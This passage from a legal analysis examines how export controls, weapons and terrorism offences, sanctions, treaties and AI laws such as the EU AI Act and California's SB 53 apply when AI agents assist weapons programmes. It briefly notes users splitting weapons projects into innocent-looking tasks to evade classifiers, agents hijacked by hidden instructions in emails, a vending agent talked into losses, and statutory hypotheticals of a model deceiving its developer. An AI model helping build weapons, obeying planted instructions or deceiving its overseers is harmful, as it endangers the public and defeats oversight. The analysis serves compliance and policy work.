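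GAO gives May 15, 2025 as the date from which companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. In practice they never had to, because BIS told its enforcement officials that month not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Many accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, treat that instruction as the end of the rule, but BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) summarises the change as a move from worldwide licensing to controls on remote computing power and on chip exports to five riskier countries.

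The withdrawal removed the list entry for closed weights, but the end-use rules could still apply if an American company emailed them to a foreign missile programme. The rules could also apply if a deployer copied a rented model onto a foreign customer's machine, which is one reason to check whether an agent described as hosted actually is.

Open weights are much harder to control. The 2025 rule excluded models whose weights the developer had published. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open development outside the system, but regulators would have gained little from requiring a licence once anybody could download the file. Just Security, in an article on blanket bans on software exports, warns that controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wants a copy. That would effectively end open access and do little about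 misuse inside the United States.

A government could still require a licence before the weights first go online. After that, controls work only "at the right chokepoints", according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The obvious candidates are the chips needed to train or run a large model, the cloud services that rent out those chips, and the physical parts of the weapon. The restriction on US persons' support could also apply to an American engineer who knowingly adapts an open model for a foreign missile programme.

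These controls give the US government little control over a model that a Chinese company develops and publishes. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States should instead regulate AI at home. For weapons work, their claim about export controls is stronger for software than for parts, which a weapons developer still has to buy.

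### The EU Dual-Use Regulation

A company based in Europe also has to check EU law. The EU Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 defines an export to include sending software or technology electronically outside the EU, or making it available there, which fits an online agent fairly well. The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so letting an Indian engineer read a drawing at a company in Munich is not in itself an export. If the drawing contains US-controlled technology, however, American rules may still apply.

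Article 4 of the regulation, the end-use clause, can require authorisation for an unlisted item that is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. It also covers items intended for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo, such as being built into military equipment, and items intended as parts for illegally exported military goods.

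The duty works differently from the American one. If the national authority informs the exporter of such a use, the exporter needs authorisation. If the exporter finds out on its own, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. Member states can also require exporters to report when they only have grounds for suspicion.

Suppose the distributor is in the EU and a customer in an embargoed country asks its agent for corrosion-resistant pumps. Sending a quote is not an export, but if the customer's messages reveal that the pumps are for a chemical weapons plant, the distributor has to notify the authority before it ships anything. It can do so only if the agent passes the warning to an employee, so the company should build that step in. The company would have a weak defence if it argued that only the agent, and nobody in the sales department, had read the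 message.

Article 8 covers technical assistance, which includes advice, training and the transfer of working knowledge, including by electronic means. Someone who explains by video call why a missile component failed is clearly giving assistance. An agent that does the same for a customer fits the wording quite well, although the drafters presumably had human advisers in mind. The article normally concerns listed dual-use items and the weapons purposes in Article 4, though member states may extend it to unlisted items. It also excludes information in the public domain, so it has no close equivalent to the ITAR rule on defence services that rely on public information.

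In the EU, weapons themselves fall mainly under national military export laws, so a company that finds no applicable control in the Dual-Use Regulation still has to check those laws.

### Applying the questions to two cases

The Yemen cell's missile software and the Moscow manager's purchases would take a compliance officer in quite different directions.

| Question | Missile software for the Yemen cell | The Moscow procurement operation |
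|---|---|---|
| What did the user receive? | Guidance and control code | Office work from Claude, and perhaps goods from suppliers |
| Is it on a control list? | Probably, if the code relates directly to the missile | The office work probably not; some of the goods may be |
| Was it already public? | The original autopilot was; the new code may not have been | Much of the supplier information was |
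| Did it reach a foreign person? | Almost certainly | Yes, if the user was who he claimed to be |
| Who was the exporter? | Anthropic, on Just Security's reading | Whoever sent the goods |
| What did the exporter know? | Unclear before the investigation | Possibly only a false account of the purpose |

The figure of 300 km comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, through which 35 governments coordinate their export rules. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A looser category includes other systems that can fly 300 km, whatever they carry. The members put these limits into their own laws.

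The cell was aiming for a range of more than 2,000 km, nearly seven times the 300 km threshold. The US end-use rule also covers design and development, so it would apply to an exporter who knew of the project even before a successful flight. A shorter range would not make the cell's guided rocket an ordinary product, because the ITAR cover many guided missiles that fly less than 300 km.

Export controls could apply even though the autopilot was open source. Claude adapted it for a missile, and those changes could have been new technical data. Helping with them could have been a defence service. A lawyer would need to compare the original and adapted versions, which outsiders cannot do because Anthropic has not published the code.

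The hardest part is establishing what the company knew. A regulator would want to know why Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests and when an employee first saw those blocks. An automated filter reacting to a few suspicious words would be weak evidence that the company knew about a missile programme. The evidence would be much stronger if an analyst had identified the project and left the account open. The public record does not establish exactly who knew what, or when.

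In the Moscow case, the main export would be the shipment of goods. A tender document that Claude wrote is unlikely to be controlled technology, and emailing a supplier to ask for a price does not export the sensors. The supplier of the German-made magnetic sensors would have to check their performance against the EU's control list, then consider the customer and the use. The manager's cover story about biomedical work was meant to get the sale through that check.

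The supplier could therefore be careful and still lack the fact it needed, because the manager described the scheme in his briefings but there is no sign that he told the sensor maker. If American goods were involved, the EAR also prohibit dealing with them while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Anthropic did not ship the goods, but it would have been in a much worse position if its staff had read the briefings and let Claude continue with the orders. European sanctions on Russia may prohibit the sale anyway, even if the sensors are not on any dual-use list.

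## Working out whether criminal law, sanctions and weapons treaties apply

Export controls deal with transfers, so they hardly apply to a person who uses an agent to plan a poison attack in their own town, but criminal law does apply. Most of the relevant offences depend on what someone knew or intended, so the same answer from an agent may help to convict one user but have no legal significance for another.

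### Offences by the person using the agent

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* bans knowingly developing, making, acquiring or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, and knowingly helping a foreign state or organisation to do so. Any purpose counts as a weapons purpose unless it is prevention, protection, genuine research or another peaceful purpose. A lesser offence covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, and prosecutors do not have to prove a plan to use it.

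The chemical weapons offence is similar and also covers helping anyone else break the ban. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the offence did not apply to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, door handle and mailbox of her husband's lover, because Congress had not meant a law on chemical warfare to cover a local assault. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to knowingly participate in developing nuclear weapons without government authority. Writing simulation code for a bomb could count as participation.

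A single alarming question to an agent is unlikely to amount to any of these crimes. An attempt requires the intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, such as buying the ingredients. A user who had that intent and had already taken such a step can be guilty of an attempt even if the agent refused to help.

A separate law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, bans teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing instructions, if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. Prosecutors used this law against the activist Rod Coronado, who had told an audience how to make a firebomb. The court refused to dismiss the case in its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, but the jury could not agree on what he had intended,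 and he later pleaded guilty. Someone who has an agent write a bomb manual and then posts it online could face the same charge. A user who only reads the agent's instructions could not, because the law applies to those who teach or distribute instructions.

Two further offences concern help for terrorists, and the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support* describes them as central to the Justice Department's terrorism cases. One covers support for particular crimes, such as a bombing, by someone who knows or intends that the support will serve them. The recipient need not be on any list. The other, set out in the U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, covers support for a group that the US government has designated. The supporter must know about the designation or know that the group engages in terrorism, but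 need not want an attack. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld this law even against people who wanted to teach such groups to settle disputes peacefully. Support includes services and expert advice, so the law could apply to a freelance engineer who has an agent write drone software for a designated group.

British law applies at an earlier stage. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to give or receive instruction in making firearms, explosives or CBRN weapons. Prosecutors do not have to start by proving a terrorist purpose, but a defendant can avoid conviction by pointing to a wholly innocent one. A user who gets such instruction from an agent seems to fit the wording, even if Parliament had a human instructor in mind. The Act also makes it an offence to collect, possess or view online information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable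 excuse. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords held that a mentally ill prisoner who collected bomb-making information to annoy his guards had no such excuse. These offences let the police act before an attack is close, but they can also punish people who would never have carried one out.

| Offence | What the person must know or intend | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| US: biological weapons | Knowing involvement, for a purpose that is not peaceful | Life |
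| US: chemical weapons | Knowing involvement, for a purpose the law does not permit | Any number of years, or death if the weapon kills |
| US: nuclear weapons | Knowing participation | Life (minimum 25 years) |
| US: teaching the making of explosives | Intent that it serve a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient intends this | 20 years |
| US: support for terrorist crimes | Knowledge or intent that the support will serve a listed crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
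| US: support for a designated group | Knowledge of the designation or of the group's terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies |
| UK: weapons training | No terrorist purpose needed, but a wholly innocent purpose is a defence | Life |
| UK: terrorist information | Knowledge of what the information is | 15 years |

### Why using an agent does not excuse the user

If a poisoner gives a nurse poison labelled as medicine and the nurse unknowingly kills a patient with it, the poisoner is guilty of murder. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out another person's crime without a guilty mind. Under a similar rule in US federal law, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is guilty as if they had done it.

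An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court might treat it as a tool. Either way, a user who has an agent order parts for a chemical weapon cannot escape liability by arguing that the software placed the order.

A user who works alone with an AI agent probably cannot be part of a conspiracy under federal law. A defendant who makes an agreement only with an undercover officer has not conspired, because the officer does not share the criminal aim, and the same reasoning probably applies to an AI agent. Prosecutors would have to prove the crime itself or an attempt.

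### Where intent is hard to prove

Splitting a project into separate tasks can hide its purpose from a jury as well as from a classifier. A single session about stabilising an aircraft gives prosecutors almost no evidence of that purpose. With the whole series, they may be able to use the disguise itself as evidence of guilt, though engineers also conceal details to protect trade secrets. One slip can be enough to reveal the purpose, such as when the Chinese electronic-warfare developer entered targets in Taiwan. Under zero data retention, the provider has no record of the sessions, so investigators have to find one on the user's devices.

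An employee may also do weapons work without knowing it. Anthropic cites Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, who said that scientists learned the programme's real purpose only when promoted to an inner circle. If a manager at the distributor has a buyer source parts for a weapon but says they are for an irrigation project, the buyer is an innocent agent and the manager is responsible. Once the buyer learns the truth, they are no longer an innocent agent. A buyer who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it may also be guilty. Under the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

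After a hijacking, the account holder has no guilty mind, but the logs may show only that their agent placed the order. The company should keep the email or web page that contained the hidden instructions, because it may be the best evidence of what happened.

Biological research can be hard to prosecute even when investigators know who did what. In the chikungunya case, the later documents described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, which could be an honest description or a way of making the work look safer. A prosecutor would have to prove that the research had no genuine peaceful purpose. Doing it at a military institute would not prove this, because armies also develop vaccines. The US offence covers conduct abroad only if an American commits it or is its victim, so it may not apply to foreign scientists.

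### When a company becomes an accomplice

Florida is testing whether an AI company can be criminally responsible for what a user did. In April 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a fatal shooting at Florida State University. He claims that ChatGPT advised the suspect on weapons, ammunition, timing and location (Gold, 2026, *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that the chatbot gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage the crime.

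*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, relies on a state law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be guilty of it. Uthmeier argues that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Because it is not, he still needs a person or company with a guilty mind. He told reporters that he would look at who knew, or should have known, about the danger. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and negligence is normally not enough to make someone an accomplice. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that in September he proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, which suggests he may not be sure that existing law is enough.

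Two Supreme Court decisions make a federal case against a provider difficult. Both arose from civil suits, but the court drew its test from the criminal law on accomplices. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The companies knew that ISIS used their platforms and had allegedly done too little to remove ISIS users. The court unanimously held that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack, which would have required conscious and culpable participation. They had treated ISIS like any other user and had no special connection to the attack.

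In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gunmakers had helped dealers illegally sell weapons that ended up with drug cartels. The court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the gunmakers assisted. Knowing that some dealers break the law does not make a gunmaker their accomplice, and failing to prevent the sales does not either, unless the gunmaker has a separate duty to act.

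An AI provider can therefore know that some customers will try to build weapons without becoming an accomplice to each of them. But an agent does more than a social network: Twitter carried messages that ISIS had written, whereas Claude wrote and tuned control software for the Yemen cell's rocket. *Taamneh* treats the amount of help and the degree of knowledge as connected, so a claimant would argue that such substantial, tailored help requires less proof of knowledge. That argument has some force in a civil suit, but in a criminal trial prosecutors would still have to prove that the company meant to help with the crime and knew about it in advance.

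*Taamneh* also left open the possibility of liability in cases involving unusually dangerous goods or unusual service. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than an ordinary practice could use. The distributor would be in a similar position if its sales staff realised that a customer was building weapons and then helped him split his orders to avoid attention, but not if it unwittingly sold him one pump.

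Under US law, a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. A model is not an employee, so a user who tells only the model about a weapon has not obviously told the company. But if an investigator reads the conversation and managers still keep the account open because the customer pays well, the company is in real danger of prosecution. Switching off an alert so that nobody sees what it detects could amount to wilful blindness.

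### Sanctions and the deceived company

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose a civil penalty on a company that did not know its customer was under sanctions, even if the customer deceived it. In 2025, the maximum penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Criminal punishment requires a wilful violation. Sanctions also cover companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned parties, even if those companies are not on any sanctions list.

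Under strict liability, ignorance is not a complete defence, so companies have a reason to check customers in advance. OFAC also considers how careful the company was and whether it reported itself. In 2021, the payment company BitPay agreed to pay about $507,000 after serving people in sanctioned countries. It had their location data, including internet addresses, but had not used it to screen them. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC nearly $3 million, partly because it sold through resellers and lacked full information about the final customers. An AI provider that sells through resellers runs the same risk, especially if one of them is a relay.

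Some dealings are exempt from sanctions. Congress has barred the president from using the main sanctions statute to block trade in information, such as books and films. OFAC does not extend this exemption to material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal. Code that an agent writes for a particular customer looks more like commissioned work than a published book, so a provider cannot count on the exemption. OFAC also issues general licences that allow whole categories of dealings, including some humanitarian supplies and internet communications, but missile software would not qualify.

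Anthropic does not say that the Yemen cell belonged to a designated group. The US State Department designated the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organisation in March 2025. If the cell were proved to have belonged to the Houthis, almost any service to it, even help with a spreadsheet, would have needed a licence or an exemption. Anthropic could face a civil penalty even though the users had hidden who they were. The crime of supporting a terrorist group would be much harder to prove, because the company must have known whom it was dealing with. The Secretary of State can approve some training and expert advice for a designated group, but not support that may be used for terrorist activity.

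If the distributor is in Europe, its position is slightly easier, because EU sanctions generally excuse a company that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them. However, a 2024 directive requires member states to make serious negligence a crime when someone trades in listed military or dual-use goods. A supplier of the magnetic sensors in the Moscow case might be excused if the biomedical story was convincing, but not if it had ignored obvious warnings. The UK dropped the knowledge requirement for civil penalties in 2022, which brought it closer to the American approach.

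### What the treaties require of states

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, or helping others make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention does the same for chemical weapons and also bans their use. Both require states to stop people on their territory from doing what the treaty forbids, and the chemical treaty explicitly requires criminal laws. An AI company can be punished under the national laws that carry out these treaties, but neither treaty lets inspectors fine it. One such law is the US biological weapons offence, which Congress said was meant to implement the Biological Weapons Convention without restricting peaceful research.

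The UN Security Council closed part of the remaining gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including states outside the conventions. Members must prohibit individuals and groups acting without a state's authority from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from helping others to do so. They must also control related materials and exports. The resolution covers missiles and drones only if they are specially designed to deliver such weapons. With an ordinary explosive warhead, the Yemen cell's planned missile would fall outside the resolution, even though it could fly far enough to worry several governments.

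The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international transfers of conventional arms but does not ban the weapons. States must refuse a transfer that would break a Security Council arms embargo or that they know would serve genocide or certain war crimes. They must assess the risks of other exports. The treaty lists missiles, warships, small arms and other equipment, together with ammunition and some parts. It does not list software or technical advice, so an agent that only writes guidance code is largely outside it. Neither the United States nor Russia is a party.

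A Security Council embargo is more relevant to Yemen. Resolution 2216 of 2015 requires states to prevent the supply of arms, and of technical assistance related to weapons, to the Houthi leaders it names and those acting for them. This could cover guidance software if the recipients belonged to the movement and a national law applied the ban to the company.

Diplomats have paid more attention to military AI than to civilian AI diverted to weapons work. Boulanin and colleagues found that talks on autonomous weapons had focused on military development, while negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military uses were beyond its scope. In September 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. That might help detect a secret weapons programme, but it would place no duty on a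 company whose agent had assisted one.

On October 30, 2026, a UN General Assembly committee adopted a resolution that sets up talks on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, according to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). States have not yet agreed on what the talks should achieve. The UN's disarmament researchers have begun to study AI agents specifically. *Agentic AI and International Security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines the risks agents pose to peace and possible ways to govern them. For now, a company deciding whether to help a customer will find the relevant rules in national law.

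### Why conventional weapons are different

Making a nerve agent for a private client is a crime in most countries. Governments buy conventional weapons for their own defence, so they license and regulate that industry instead of banning it, and an engineer who designs a missile for a client may simply work for a defence company.

In the United States, however, making an explosive rocket at home without registering it is a crime, and producing an aircraft-seeking missile without government authority carries at least 25 years in prison. Countries that have joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions must punish people who make these weapons. But no general US offence covers writing software for a weapon, and most of the documented conventional weapons cases consisted of such work. The table applies these rules to five of Anthropic's cases.

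| Case | Law that might apply | What the public evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen missile cell | Terrorism offences, sanctions and the UN embargo | Whether the members belonged to a designated group |
| Russian drone swarm | Sanctions, if a sanctioned body paid for it | Who the funders were |
| Chinese anti-torpedo system | Mainly export law | Whether any crime took place apart from export violations |
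| Moscow procurement | Sanctions and export law | Who received the goods |
| Chikungunya research | Biological weapons offences | Whether the purpose was peaceful, and whether US law applies |

A provider's rules can be stricter than the law. Anthropic bans weapons design and development, so it could close the anti-torpedo account without proving a crime. The distributor can also refuse to machine missile parts for a customer whose work is legal. But if the distributor reports a customer to the police, it should describe what he ordered and not call him a criminal just because he broke its terms.

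Lawmakers could make it an offence to knowingly help build an armed drone or missile without a government's authorisation. That would narrow the legal gap between CBRN and conventional weapons, and it might cover a freelance group like the one in Russia if its claim to state funding was false. The offence would be difficult to draft, because the same wording could criminalise volunteers who build drones for Ukraine or engineers whose licence covers a slightly different product. It also would not cover the Chinese anti-torpedo project, whose intended customer was a navy.

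## Working out whether AI laws and civil liability apply

Whether someone has broken export or criminal law mostly depends on what they sent, knew or intended. AI laws impose duties on the companies that build and run AI systems, usually before anyone has been hurt. Civil liability lets an injured person claim compensation afterwards. A company needs to check whether it is large enough to have duties under an AI law, whether the harms the law covers include weapons work, and how soon it must report an incident.

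### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). This does not necessarily exempt a coding agent used for weapons work. An agent on general sale has many civilian customers, and a missile engineer who signs up under a false name does not turn it into a military product. Under the Act's explanatory text, the exclusion applies "if, and insofar as" the purpose is military (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 24*).

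The customer's own use may still be excluded, because the exclusion applies to private companies as well as public bodies. If a defence contractor in Munich uses the agent only to design torpedo countermeasures, the contractor has no duties under the Act for that use, but the agent's supplier still has its own duties. The exclusion also refers only to AI systems, so it does not remove the separate duties that apply to the models those systems are built on.

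On its website, the European Commission describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Act itself, the exemption depends on how somebody markets or uses a system, and a company should go by the Act. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, points out that national security, which is excluded, is hard to separate from public security, which is not. This matters more to a firm that sells agents to the police than to one whose customer deceives it.

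### Duties on the most capable models

The Act's main duties on misuse fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could have wide effects in the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they warn in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The distributor with the purchasing agent rents its model, so it is not one of these providers.

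These providers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, and regulators presume that a provider which follows it complies with the Act. A provider that does not sign the Code must show compliance another way.

Before release, a provider following the Code identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable, with a margin for error. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the provider repeats this process until every identified risk is acceptable. The provider also sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining its decision.

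After release, the provider has to monitor the model, including any of its own agents that run on it. This duty is relevant to the documented weapons cases because several of them involved Anthropic's own coding agent.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets these deadlines for a first report to the AI Office:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
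|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. This report covers the victims, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It keeps the records for at least five years.

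All of these deadlines depend on harm. The Yemen cell's rocket test appears to have failed, and Anthropic reports no casualties, so the public facts do not clearly require a report under the Code. Under the Code, an event like this is a near miss if it could have become a serious incident. Providers must take near misses into account when they assess risk, but have no deadline for reporting them. If a later rocket killed someone and Anthropic suspected that Claude's code had contributed, it would have ten days to report the death.

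Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on models released after the duties began in August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The office can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, gave the office further enforcement powers. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the reasoning behind that law.

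### Whether the Code covers conventional weapons

The Code's fixed list of risks omits conventional weapons, but providers must also look for other systemic risks, starting from broad categories that include public safety and public security. The model capabilities they must consider include CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". A missile programme's use of an agent to write guidance code or find parts fits that wording fairly naturally.

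A provider could reply that "other such" means weapons comparable to CBRN weapons. It could also point out that a systemic risk must, by definition, be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One guided rocket in Yemen might not meet the last two conditions.

On the first condition, Opus 5 did much better than the downloadable Kimi K3 in some of Anthropic's drone tests, which suggests that part of this risk is specific to the most advanced models. As for scale, a model that can write attack software for one customer can write it for thousands, some of whom may target European airports.

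Providers of the strongest coding models should therefore assess the risk that their models could help develop conventional weapons, and record their reasoning. If a provider never considered this risk, the AI Office would have a good argument that the provider had not followed the Code. That argument would be weaker if the provider had considered the risk and given sensible reasons for deciding it was not systemic. A provider that does identify the risk as systemic has more freedom to decide what level of risk is acceptable, because only the four listed risks always require measurable capability tiers.

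### What deployers owe in the EU

Most of the Act's duties on finished systems apply only if a system is high-risk. That category covers systems that are safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Weapons design and industrial purchasing are not on the list, so the distributor's agent is probably not high-risk, even though it can get a weapon part machined.

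Marketing could change that. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the other materials show such uses are feasible. If the distributor sold its agent to other companies for "any business task", it could face high-risk duties it had not planned for. The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

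A company that provides a high-risk system must manage reasonably foreseeable misuse and make the system resilient against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour. These duties would apply to many cases of hijacking. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act's examples, such as poisoned training data, are a poor match for an agent that carries out a malicious plan in many innocent-looking steps. A company that deploys a high-risk system must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs, but it does not have to anticipate new malicious uses.

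A deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. A company that rents an agent should ask for this information before connecting the agent to anything dangerous, because it may have no legal right to the information if the system is not high-risk.

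### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting fine-tuning, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so some models have duties in Europe but none in California. Large developers, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of the models, normally every three months (Mayer Brown, 2025).

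The statutory text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) requires both parts of the definition of catastrophic risk to be met, although Wharton's summary lists them as if either were enough. The first part, the scale of harm, requires that the model materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

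The second part requires that the model give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists murder as one of those crimes.

Suppose a frontier model writes guidance code for a rocket at an engineer's request, and the rocket kills 60 people. The death toll is high enough for SB 53 to treat this as a catastrophic risk, but the law does not do so because the weapon is conventional and a person directed the work. It would be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if the engineer had instead used the model's expert help to kill 60 people with nerve gas.

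The Russian drone swarm comes closer, because its design left attacks to software on the drones. But Claude wrote code for the swarm and was not the model on board. A prosecutor or regulator would have to argue that writing the software was autonomous conduct, which is difficult because a team was giving Claude instructions.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mentions an exclusion for publicly accessible information. A developer could rely on this exclusion if its model had only repeated a published virology method, but would have more trouble doing so if the model had designed the experiments, as Claude did for the orthopoxvirus application.

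California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in immediate danger (CalMatters, 2025). Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by a loss of control or stolen model weights, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. They do not include a customer deceiving the developer. On the public evidence, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report any of its eleven weapons and biology cases.

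Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does not require developers to reduce catastrophic risks. This is largely right, because each developer writes its own framework. The state can still fine a large developer that promises a safeguard and does not provide it, so the law has more force against a company with a detailed framework than against one with a vague one.

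### New York, Illinois and the other California bills

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After the governor signed it, lawmakers rewrote it to closely follow California's size thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, so it has much the same gap for conventional weapons. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with duties in both states should build its procedures around the New York deadline and keep a separate procedure for the 24-hour warnings.

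A developer that does business in Illinois should apply the same checks to SB 315. It needs to compare the bill's final text with California's line by line, because a small change in a definition could make the law cover missiles or drones. A difference in what starts the reporting period could also matter more than the number of days allowed.

Two other California bills are mainly about who checks AI companies. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow conduct rules. Neither version would have required developers to look for weapons work, but in a weapons case, SB 813 might have made it harder for an injured person to win a lawsuit against a certified company.

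None of these state laws gives the distributor duties merely because it runs an agent on someone else's frontier model. They may still affect the distributor through its contract with the model's provider, if the provider starts asking what its customers are doing.

### The White House accord and federal law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it as law.

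The accord could still matter indirectly. If a company falsely tells customers or investors that an auditor has checked its controls, consumer or securities law may apply. A court in a negligence case might also look at the accord as evidence of what careful companies do. The distributor is not a party to the accord and gains no rights under it.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to follow SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a copy of SB 53, developers nationwide would have to report incidents, but the law would not cover most conventional weapons work.

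### Can rules written for models govern agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU rules treat AI as a product that a regulator can examine before release, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on the tools, people and data around it. In one of their examples, Anthropic had an AI agent run a vending machine. An improved version performed much better in the company's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its developer had tested it in realistic conditions but did not foresee what new users would persuade it to do.

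For weapons work, a regulator may therefore learn little from a test of the model about a purchasing agent with access to a workshop and a warehouse. Even the Act's requirement to manage risks throughout a system's life covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore doubt that better model tests alone would solve the problem.

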